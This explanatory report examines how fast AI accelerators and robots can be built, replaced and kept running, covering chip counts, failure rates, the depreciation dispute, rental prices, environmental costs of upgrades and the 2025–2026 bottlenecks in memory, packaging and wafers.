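# Material and physical limits on renewing AI processors and robots

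## Why AI progress depends on building new hardware

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors in large data centres, and developers have made these systems more capable in large part by using more and faster processors each year. Some processors eventually fail, and others fall so far behind newer designs that they are no longer worth the cost of their electricity. Robots, which extend automation to physical work, also wear out. Progress in AI and robotics therefore depends on hardware renewal, which means building new processors and robots to replace retired ones and enlarge the stock.

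The stock is all the hardware in use at a given moment, and the flow is what manufacturers build, or owners retire, in a year. Service life, the number of years a device stays in use before it fails or stops being worth running, affects how much of the stock owners retire each year. If processors last five years and their ages are evenly spread, owners have to replace a fifth of the stock every year to keep it the same size, and the stock grows only if production exceeds that.

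AI developers have needed a great deal of additional hardware. They create a model by training it, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal values to fit a large amount of data. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger machines. The biggest now hold more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. In December 2026, Our World in Data, a research publisher, put the growth at roughly 4.3-fold a year, but about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure for training computation.

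### Counting computing power

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for AI arithmetic. A large language model produces each word of its output through billions of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. An accelerator suits this work far better than an ordinary processor because it performs thousands of similar simple operations at once, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of varied instructions. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (descendants of graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts total shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

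A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP per second measure speed. The highest training estimate that Our World in Data reports is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. At that speed, one H100 would need about 15,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and 100,000 of them would need about eight weeks. In practice it would take longer, because no real training run sustains the rated speed.

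Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by the ratio of that chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

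H100-equivalents can mislead because they are based on paper specifications for arithmetic, while running a model also depends on how quickly memory feeds the processor. Li (2026) estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore considerably understate how much more useful the hardware has become for that kind of work.

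A model's capability also depends on software. Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that gives the same AI performance for less computing work. Effective compute is the amount of physical computing work multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose a developer can run 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and a new method then reaches the same performance with half the work. The same hardware now provides 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to the old method. If the developer also obtains 2.5 times as much hardware, effective compute rises to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doubling either factor doubles effective compute, so in principle a developer can make up for slow hardware growth with faster software progress.

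### More chips, better chips, older chips

There are three ways to gain physical computing power: build more chips, build better ones, or keep the old ones running for longer.

Most of the growth in training compute so far has come from using more chips and better chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, about 27% to higher performance per chip, and the remaining 33% to longer training runs. Longer runs occupy the same machines for more weeks, but they don't extend the machines' service life or add to the world's computing capacity.

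Improvements in chips are also hard to separate from increases in their number, because part of the improvement in a "better" chip comes from putting more silicon in the package. Each finished Nvidia Blackwell package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counted each die as a GPU when he spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, whereas Epoch AI counts 3 million packages.

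Keeping old chips adds little capacity while production is growing fast. If the capacity built each year grows 2.5-fold annually, the latest year's output makes up 60% of everything ever built, and the latest two years' output 84%. Doubling the service life from three years to six would then increase the capacity in use by only about 6%, whereas it would double that capacity if production were flat. The value of old hardware and the burden of replacing it therefore depend heavily on how fast the industry is growing. Epoch AI's working assumption is a lifespan of three to six years, but this figure is disputed.

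### Rate limits and quantity limits

A rate limit restricts how much hardware manufacturers can build per year. A current example is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips mounted beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Even a buyer with unlimited money could not have bought much more of it that year, but the three companies can build more factories given a few years.

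A quantity limit restricts how much hardware anyone can ever build or run. The usual example is the supply of a metal such as copper, because miners could extract only a finite amount from the Earth's crust. More factories would just use up the metal sooner, unless recyclers recovered it from old equipment or engineers found a substitute.

A fixed rate limit caps the stock of working devices at the number built each year multiplied by their service life. If the world could build 10 million H100-equivalents a year and each lasted five years, the stock would level off at 50 million. It could stay at that level for as long as the factories kept working, and adding factories would raise it. A quantity limit, without recycling or substitution, would eventually stop production, and the stock would then shrink as devices wore out.

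Order books, prices and construction schedules reveal a rate limit within a few years, whereas claims about quantity limits rest on geology and on assumptions about recycling and substitution decades or more ahead. A shortage today is therefore weak evidence for a quantity limit. Memory was scarce in 2025, for example, because factories could not keep up with orders, so that shortage is not evidence of how much raw material is left in the ground.

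### How fast new capacity is arriving

The best current measurement, from late October 2026, is Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when it was doubling in under five months. Epoch AI describes 2023 as a surge, led by Nvidia's new H100, that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next design, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July.

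The 2.5-fold figure describes growth in the flow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, and that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of that year. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. If the flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will approach the same rate.

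Chip companies do not consistently publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI has to work backwards, mostly from money. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps for Nvidia, the largest seller:

- Start from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing products, which came to $111 billion for February to October 2025.
- Divide that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales mix.
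- Divide each share by an estimated average price, for instance $33,000 to $42,000 for one version of the Blackwell chip, to get a number of chips.

Epoch AI then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated speed to convert the totals into H100-equivalents. For Google's TPUs, the researchers start with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimate the price from production costs and profit margins. Epoch AI has the least confidence in the Amazon figures, which rely on one disclosure of volumes, information about Amazon's large data centres and analysts' estimates.

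Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's shipments can be partly checked against figures from Huang, who disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 15% error on Blackwell is tolerable for this purpose, but because Blackwell is the more powerful chip, the error affects the total more in H100-equivalents than in units. Most of the published 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates every quarter by the same proportion doesn't change the ratio between quarters, though an error that differs between chip generations would.

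Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips from its total. This omission probably makes little difference for now, because the data start in 2022 at the earliest and recent sales far exceed older ones. It would matter if growth slowed sharply.

For questions about factories and materials, the estimate's main weakness is that it combines the number of chips with their performance. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip had therefore become about a fifth more powerful in three months. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown roughly 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the chips sold since 2024 followed that trend, which is only a rough assumption,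 the number of chips has also grown about 1.6-fold a year, because the 2.5-fold growth in total computing power is approximately the product of the two. That growth therefore does not imply 2.5 times as many chips or 2.5 times as much metal.

Even 2.5-fold a year is slower than the growth of more than 4-fold in training compute. Part of the gap is explained by longer training runs and by the leading developers' growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year, and still held only 10% to 15% of the operational total. That leaves considerable room to grow, but once the leaders hold most of the world's chips, their growth can be no faster than total production allows. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output already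 appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

### Where opinion divides

People who accept most of these figures still disagree about their consequences. Some expect physical constraints to slow growth this decade but not stop it. Epoch AI examined the potential bottlenecks in a study of trends to 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind, and concluded that each could probably be overcome. Others expect growth to slow markedly because of lead times, the delays between deciding to build a factory or power station and having it work. Some argue that finite supplies of metal must end hardware renewal in the long run. Others doubt that hardware is decisive and expect better software to sustain progress even if the stock of chips stops growing.

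## How long processors last and how much new production replaces them

Replacing old processors currently takes only a small share of chip production. Output has grown so fast that the chips now reaching the end of their service lives come from years when factories made far less. If growth slowed to the pace of a mature industry, replacement would take most of the output.

### Replacement in a growing stock

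Suppose manufacturers build P units of computing power a year, measured for instance in H100-equivalents, and P grows at a continuous rate g. For the measured 2.5-fold yearly growth, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92. Suppose also that every device works for exactly L years and then leaves service. The devices retiring today are those that manufacturers built L years ago, when production was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). Retirements per year are therefore

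P · e^(−gL).

The stock is everything manufacturers built during the last L years. Adding up that output gives

P · (1 − e^(−gL)) / g.

If production grows at a continuous annual rate g and chips last L years, the share of current production needed to replace retired chips is e^(−gL). When production grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises about 98-fold in five years, so replacing chips that last five years takes about 1% of current output. At 10% annual growth, it takes 62%.

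| Yearly growth of production | Share needed for replacement, L = 3 | L = 5 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.6-fold | 24% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 75% | 62% | 47% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, a limit on the rate of production would take several years to stop the stock of processors from growing. If production froze at its present level P after years of 2.5-fold annual growth, and processors lasted five years (L = 5), the stock at the moment of the freeze would equal only about 1.08 years of current production. Factories would keep adding P a year, while retirements would start at 1% of P and rise as the larger recent batches aged, to 16% after three years, 40% after four and 100% after five. The stock would nearly double in the first year and level off after five years at P·L, about 4.6 times its starting size.

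Replacement takes a larger share of production when measured in chips instead of computing power, because the number of chips has grown more slowly. If that number grows 1.6-fold a year, which is a rough estimate, the chips retiring after five years equal about a tenth of the number that factories now build. A new chip does the work of about ten five-year-old ones, so an owner who only wants to preserve computing power still needs just 1% of production. An owner who replaces every retired chip uses about ten times as much production and ends up with far more computing power than before.

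### How often processors fail

Most published figures on processor failures count interrupted computations rather than dead chips, so they are easy to misread as showing how often processors break. Training spreads a single computation over thousands of processors working in lockstep, so a fault in one can stop them all.

The most quoted figures on GPU failures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, extrapolated from these 220 faults to an annual failure rate of about 9%, or 27% over three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta counted interruptions, not replaced cards, and that most GPU memory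 errors are resolved by a repair inside the chip and a restart.

Recent Nvidia GPUs have spare rows of memory, which they use to replace rows with faults that error correction cannot fix. If the replacement fails, the chip can sometimes contain the fault by ending only the program that was using the bad row. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that these mechanisms kept the GPU usable after 71% of such faults. The study used 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Delta's 848 GPUs of the A100's generation produced 63,253 errors, but only six of those GPUs (0.7%) had the serious memory faults, mostly during testing, and operators probably replaced them. Each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. Very few of Delta's GPUs therefore seem to have failed permanently, despite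 the frequent errors.

Replacement counts for Delta support the same conclusion. Zeoli reports that operators replaced six cards among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. That works out at 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. These rates imply that only two of the six cards were H100s, which is too few to say whether the newer chip is less reliable. Two failures in that much running time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's H100s were also running at only about 20% utilisation when Cui and colleagues examined them, so their replacement rate may understate wear under heavy AI work.

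Some evidence suggests that newer chips fault more often. *Leto* (2026), which presents a method for restarting interrupted training, reports that one production study found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory as on A100s with 40. Most of that difference could reflect the larger memory, which is 2.4 times the size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them from hardware. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 8 hardware interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, close to the Llama 3 rate. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

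The best available record for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, covers a single cluster for 55 days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 B200 chips that trained a language model in South Korea in late 2025. Operators recorded 17 failures, ten of which carried a GPU error code. Ten in 55 days is about 13 a year per 100 GPUs, but Nvidia's prescribed remedies for those codes are a program restart, a GPU reset or a reboot, not a new card. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training run. Some of the excluded servers had only slowed down, which is enough to delay every other machine in the job.

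Large clusters have frequent failures even when each chip is fairly reliable. Lablup recounts that Meta's study of two research clusters with roughly 24,000 A100s found that failures became more frequent as clusters grew. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That rate corresponds to one failure per GPU every five or six years, and many of those failures would be recoverable.

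*Leto* cites less reassuring evidence from ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved only 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs, compared with 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM reported failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If these failures were permanent, IBM would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware every year. But repaired machines go back into service, and a failure may be in a network card, disk or cable rather than the GPU.

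The only long-term data on large numbers of GPUs come from older supercomputers. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* summarises a survival study of the GPUs in Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Titan's GPUs sat in stacked cages, and cold air entered from below, so the lowest ones ran coolest. In the lowest cage, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. At six years, survival there ranged from above 90% at the best-cooled positions to just over 60% at the worst. Cooling evidently matters a lot, and current AI chips draw much more power than Titan's did. Titan's successor, Summit, ran 27,756 Nvidia V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of them ever had an uncorrectable double-bit memory error, a figure that excludes other kinds of failure.

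The fixed-life model ignores chips that break early. If a constant fraction h of the stock instead breaks each year regardless of age, and owners retire nothing else, the stock approaches P/(g + h) and replacing failed chips takes h/(g + h) of production. When production grows 2.5-fold a year, a 1% annual failure rate takes about 1% of production, and the 9% rate extrapolated from Llama 3 would take about 9%. At 10% annual growth, those failure rates would take roughly a tenth and a half of production, respectively. Replacing broken chips therefore takes a small share of today's production even on pessimistic assumptions, but it could take a large share in a slow-growing industry. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, so their failure rate at eight years is still unknown.

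### When owners retire working chips

Most chips that large clouds have retired so far seem to have been in working order. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in 2025, and both had already dropped the older K80. Zeoli puts the ages of these models at about nine, eight and seven years, and says none was retired because its chips had stopped working. Those ages are counted from each model's launch, but clouds keep installing a model for years afterwards, so the typical card had served for less time. Software changes can also hasten retirement. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from the new version of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs.

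An owner with room to spare profits most by keeping a chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, because the purchase price is already spent. Amazon first rented out the A100 in 2020 at $4.10 an hour, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, most of it for data centre space and only about $0.05 for power. At the same rate of decline, rents would take another five to seven years to reach that cost, when the model would be 11 to 13 years old. This crude extrapolation assumes that the cards still work and that the data centre has spare electricity. Without spare electricity, an old chip takes up power that a better one could use, so replacing it early can be worthwhile.

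### The depreciation dispute

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its assumed useful life, and the amount charged against profit each year is called depreciation. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the yearly charge is $6,667 over six years or $13,333 over three. A company that assumes too long a life therefore reports too much profit in the early years.

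In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation by assuming that processors last five or six years, while Nvidia was bringing out a new design roughly every year. He estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*).

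Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, answered that A100s, launched in 2020, were still fully utilised. A company spokesperson also pointed to the resale market, where buyers take chips that no longer suit the largest training runs and use them for less demanding work. The research firm Alpine Macro gave further reasons for long lives: better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch, running finished models rarely requires the latest chip, and China wanted more chips than it could get.

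Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, disputed the resale argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Resale can support a five- or six-year life only if there are enough buyers for old chips and new supply does not swamp the market. Kshirsagar doubted both conditions. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $115 billion a year, far more than the market for older chips, and anyone buying a used H100 also needs the power, cooling and expertise to run it. The likely buyers are therefore much the same companies as the likely sellers. Rental prices seemed to confirm his doubts. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which Kshirsagar took to be little more than running costs.

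Much of this disagreement is about what a chip costs to run. If Zeoli is right that an A100 costs $0.40 to run, one rented at $1.35 was earning more than three times its running cost, and its owner had good reason to keep it. Kshirsagar gives no figure for running costs, so Zeoli's position is better supported, although it too rests on one analyst's estimate. Kshirsagar also argues, more narrowly, that a chip can be worth running at a rent too low to recover what the owner paid, and this does not depend on Zeoli's figure.

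Some people have argued that processors fail much sooner. The claim that data-centre GPUs last "one to three years" comes from an unnamed person who claimed to be a principal architect at Alphabet, Google's parent, but Shilov could not verify who the person was. Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like a paid expert interview, which gave the source an incentive to sound certain. Google has since reported eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon Web Services said that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in reporting long lives, and a server can stay in service while its owner replaces failed GPUs. Their statements are still hard to reconcile with a three-year limit, because Amazon had by then been renting out A100s for more than five years.

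Zeoli thinks a chip brings in most of its money early, so both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. By Zeoli's account, an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 netted $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it netted $12,000 a year after that, it would bring in about $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two. Even if a six-year life is right, equal yearly depreciation charges overstate profits while most of a company's chips are young. If the number of installed chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old, compared with 33% if the number stays constant.

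Accounting affects hardware renewal mainly through funding, since a chip's working life doesn't depend on its depreciation schedule or end when it is written off. If long schedules prove to have overstated profits, lenders and shareholders may become less willing to pay for the next round of chips, and production could then slow for lack of orders.

### Rental prices and scarcity

Rents have risen since Kshirsagar wrote, which favours keeping processors in use for longer. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to surging demand for AI models, both open ones and Anthropic's Claude, and to newly funded developers competing for chips. The higher rents lasted into the autumn. In mid-October, an index of actual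 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Contracts for old chips have lengthened too. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. It also rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of their original price when an earlier contract ended. The A100 model will be nine years old in 2029, but Nvidia made it until 2024, so these cards may be several years younger.

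Owners keep chips in service longer when new ones are scarce. When new chips are plentiful, customers move to them, rents for old chips fall towards running costs, and owners switch the old chips off. During a shortage, customers bid for whatever is available, so older hardware stays profitable. The service life L in the model is therefore not constant. If factories could not expand, owners would keep chips longer, and the stock would level off higher than a fixed L suggests. With L at eight years instead of five, the final stock would be 60% larger. Physical failure would eventually limit how long owners could keep chips running.

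During the shortage, rental prices have risen most for the newest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median advertised prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The listings in each group changed over the two years, so part of the increase for the newest chips may come from more expensive models entering the market. Even so, the fall in prices for the oldest chips suggests that scarcity delays obsolescence but does not prevent it.

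There are signs that the shortage may ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers report that some start-ups have more capacity than they can use. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that the price of AI output had dropped during 2026 while GPU rents rose, and that businesses' spending on AI had slowed sharply even as they used more of it. Rents cannot keep rising faster than what customers pay for the output. If rents fell back to their late-2025 level, the A100 would probably still cover its running costs, but the least efficient chips might not.

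### When replacement pays environmentally

Replacing a chip can harm the environment even when it makes financial sense, because making the new chip uses energy, water and metals before it saves any electricity. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, measured this trade-off for a single server of the kind a university laboratory might own. They trained an image-recognition model on GPUs from five Nvidia generations, recorded the whole server's electricity use, and calculated the environmental impact of different upgrade choices from 2021 to 2026. The server started with an RTX 2080 Ti bought in 2019. Its owner could keep that card, replace it with an RTX A6000 in 2021, or do that and then upgrade again to an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024.

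The results below, in kilograms of CO₂-equivalent, are for German electricity and a constant workload. The first workload would keep the original card busy 30% of the time, and the second 90%.

| Replacement | Added by making the new card | Saved in use, 30% workload | Saved in use, 90% workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in 2021 | 253 | 251 | 752 |
| Second, in 2024 | 227 | 39 | 118 |

The first replacement left total emissions about the same at the lighter workload and clearly reduced them at the heavier one. The second did not reduce them at either workload, because the A6000 was already efficient and the new card had only three years to offset the emissions from its manufacture. At the heavier workload, it would have needed almost six. The calculation is somewhat biased against late purchases, since it assigns all of a card's manufacturing emissions to the period before 2027 even if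 the card could keep working after that. When the workload started high and doubled every three years, the original card could not keep up and had to be replaced once, but a second replacement cut total emissions by only 2%.

Location matters as much as workload. In Poland, where electricity is more carbon-intensive, upgrading could cut emissions by 1.2 tonnes under the constant heavy workload. In Sweden, where electricity is low-carbon, most of the emissions came from manufacturing, so a more efficient card could save little. Replacing the entire server along with the GPU was much worse, raising total emissions by 51% compared with keeping the old card in the German server with the heavier workload.

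Updating software and turning off idle servers cost less than new hardware and often cut emissions more. Failing to update PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, raised the German server's emissions by 23% at the lighter workload and 35% at the heavier one. Leaving the server on when idle raised them by 64% and 16%, respectively. The largest effect came from how the owner used faster cards. Keeping every new card busy 90% of the time, instead of doing the same work in fewer hours, raised emissions in Germany by 4.7 tonnes, several times more than any upgrade saved there.

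López-Rauhut and colleagues studied one task on one server, left out cooling, and give their manufacturing figures only as orders of magnitude. Their carbon results should not be applied directly to large data centres, where chips run harder and saving electricity matters more. Their finding on minerals depends much less on how the chips are used. Using a more efficient card does not recover the metals used to make it, so every replacement increased mineral depletion, by 10% for one new GPU, 19% for two, and 266% when the owner replaced the whole server each time.

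## Chip fabrication: wafers, memory and packaging

Replacing old processors takes little of today's chip output, so the growth of the world's computing capacity depends mainly on how quickly manufacturers can make more chips. In an AI accelerator, advanced packaging joins logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only a handful of companies can make any of these three components, and the scarcest one limits how many accelerators the industry can ship. Packaging was the scarcest at the start of 2025, and memory was by the end of the year. In 2026, memory has remained scarce, and packaging and logic wafers have also become hard to get.

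### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, contains two large logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. The logic dies come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Each starts as part of a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern repeatedly across the disc. A chemical bath washes away part of the film, and reactive gas then etches the material that the film no longer protects. Other machines deposit metal or insulation and polish the surface flat for the next layer. TSMC repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together. The work typically takes three months or more.

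TSMC then tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart, which takes one to four weeks. Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through each memory die, fills them with metal, and stacks eight or twelve dies. The metal columns carry far more data at once than the connections of an ordinary memory chip.

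The last stage is advanced packaging, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS. TSMC sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base that connects to the circuit board. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before shipment. The memory must arrive before packaging begins. A more detailed Epoch AI methodology gives a lag of only 10 weeks for logic, because the count starts when the wafer is complete. Adding three months of wafer processing gives at least five months from blank wafer to shipped accelerator. Even if every factory had spare capacity, an order placed today would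 produce no additional chips before next spring.

### Yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

e^(−A·D),

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every 20 square centimetres, about 95% of phone processors measuring 1 square centimetre would be perfect, but only 67% of AI dies measuring 8. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50% to 85% for advanced dies. Designers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part and selling the rest.

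Some processors fail during packaging, which is expensive because TSMC has to discard the dies and memory along with the package. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages succeed with the older version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer with the version that Blackwell needs.

Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, enough for 30 accelerators with two dies each. If 70% of the dies work and packaging succeeds 95% of the time, the wafer yields about 20 accelerators, and making a million accelerators takes about 50,000 wafers. Raising the die yield from 70% to 80% would give 14% more accelerators from the same wafers.

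### Which component limited production in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90% of the world's 2025 supply of advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Advanced wafers here are those made with the 3-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing generations, whose names no longer describe any particular dimension on the chip.

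To estimate what the four companies used, the researchers took their figures for chip sales, shifted them back in time by the manufacturing lags, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. They then multiplied the number of chips by the silicon, memory and packaging in each one, allowing for yield. The supply side needed a different method for each component:

- For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing generation by an estimated price per wafer, around $20,000 at 3 nanometres, and scaled the result up to include other manufacturers.
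- For memory, they used the dollar value of the HBM market, which Micron put at $35 billion in 2025.
- For packaging, they took analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between.

The more detailed version gives slightly lower shares. The table below lists them with the amount the four designers spent, and its last column shows how far the designers could have expanded without new factories by taking everyone else's supply.

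| Component | Share used by the four designers | Their spending | Largest possible expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | $31.5 billion | 1.1-fold |
| Advanced packaging | about 87% | $8.3 billion | 1.1-fold |
| Advanced logic | about 10% | $7.0 billion | 10-fold |

Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks and that logic was a softer constraint. Accelerator designers could outbid phone companies for more of TSMC's logic dies. They had hardly any other buyers to outbid for HBM or packaging, so making more accelerators required more factories.

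The shares alone do not quite prove this. For packaging, Epoch AI compares use with capacity, so a share near 100% means that the production lines were full. The four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC expanded. For memory, Epoch AI compares purchases with total sales, so the four could have bought 90% of all HBM sold even if the factories had been half idle. The evidence that the factories were not idle comes from SK Hynix and Micron, which had sold their entire output for the year.

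The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that rise came from newer chips, since a B300 carries 3.6 times as much memory as an H100. Another part came from American export controls, which largely shut Chinese buyers out of the market after December 2024. This raised the American companies' share while leaving them more memory to buy, so the rise in share overstates how much the market tightened.

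The inputs involve a good deal of guesswork. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, the chip counts are estimates, and Google's and Amazon's stocks of unfinished chips are not included. The HBM figure for late 2025 depends heavily on how Epoch AI divides up Nvidia's inventory. Other analysts' results are close, however. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM spending at 68%, against Epoch AI's 69%, and SemiAnalysis' counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers were only slightly lower than Epoch AI's. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from the same analysts. Still, such errors are too small to explain the contrast between the components. Even if the true share of logic were double the estimate, AI designers could have expanded four- or fivefold by outbidding other buyers.

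### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory has been the most visible shortage of 2026, and the shortage has spread well beyond AI. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM and have shifted more of their capacity to HBM. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a projection that data centres will take about 70% of all memory output in 2026. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix, Nvidia's main memory supplier, has moved furthest from ordinary DRAM towards HBM, and its profit margins have risen as a result.

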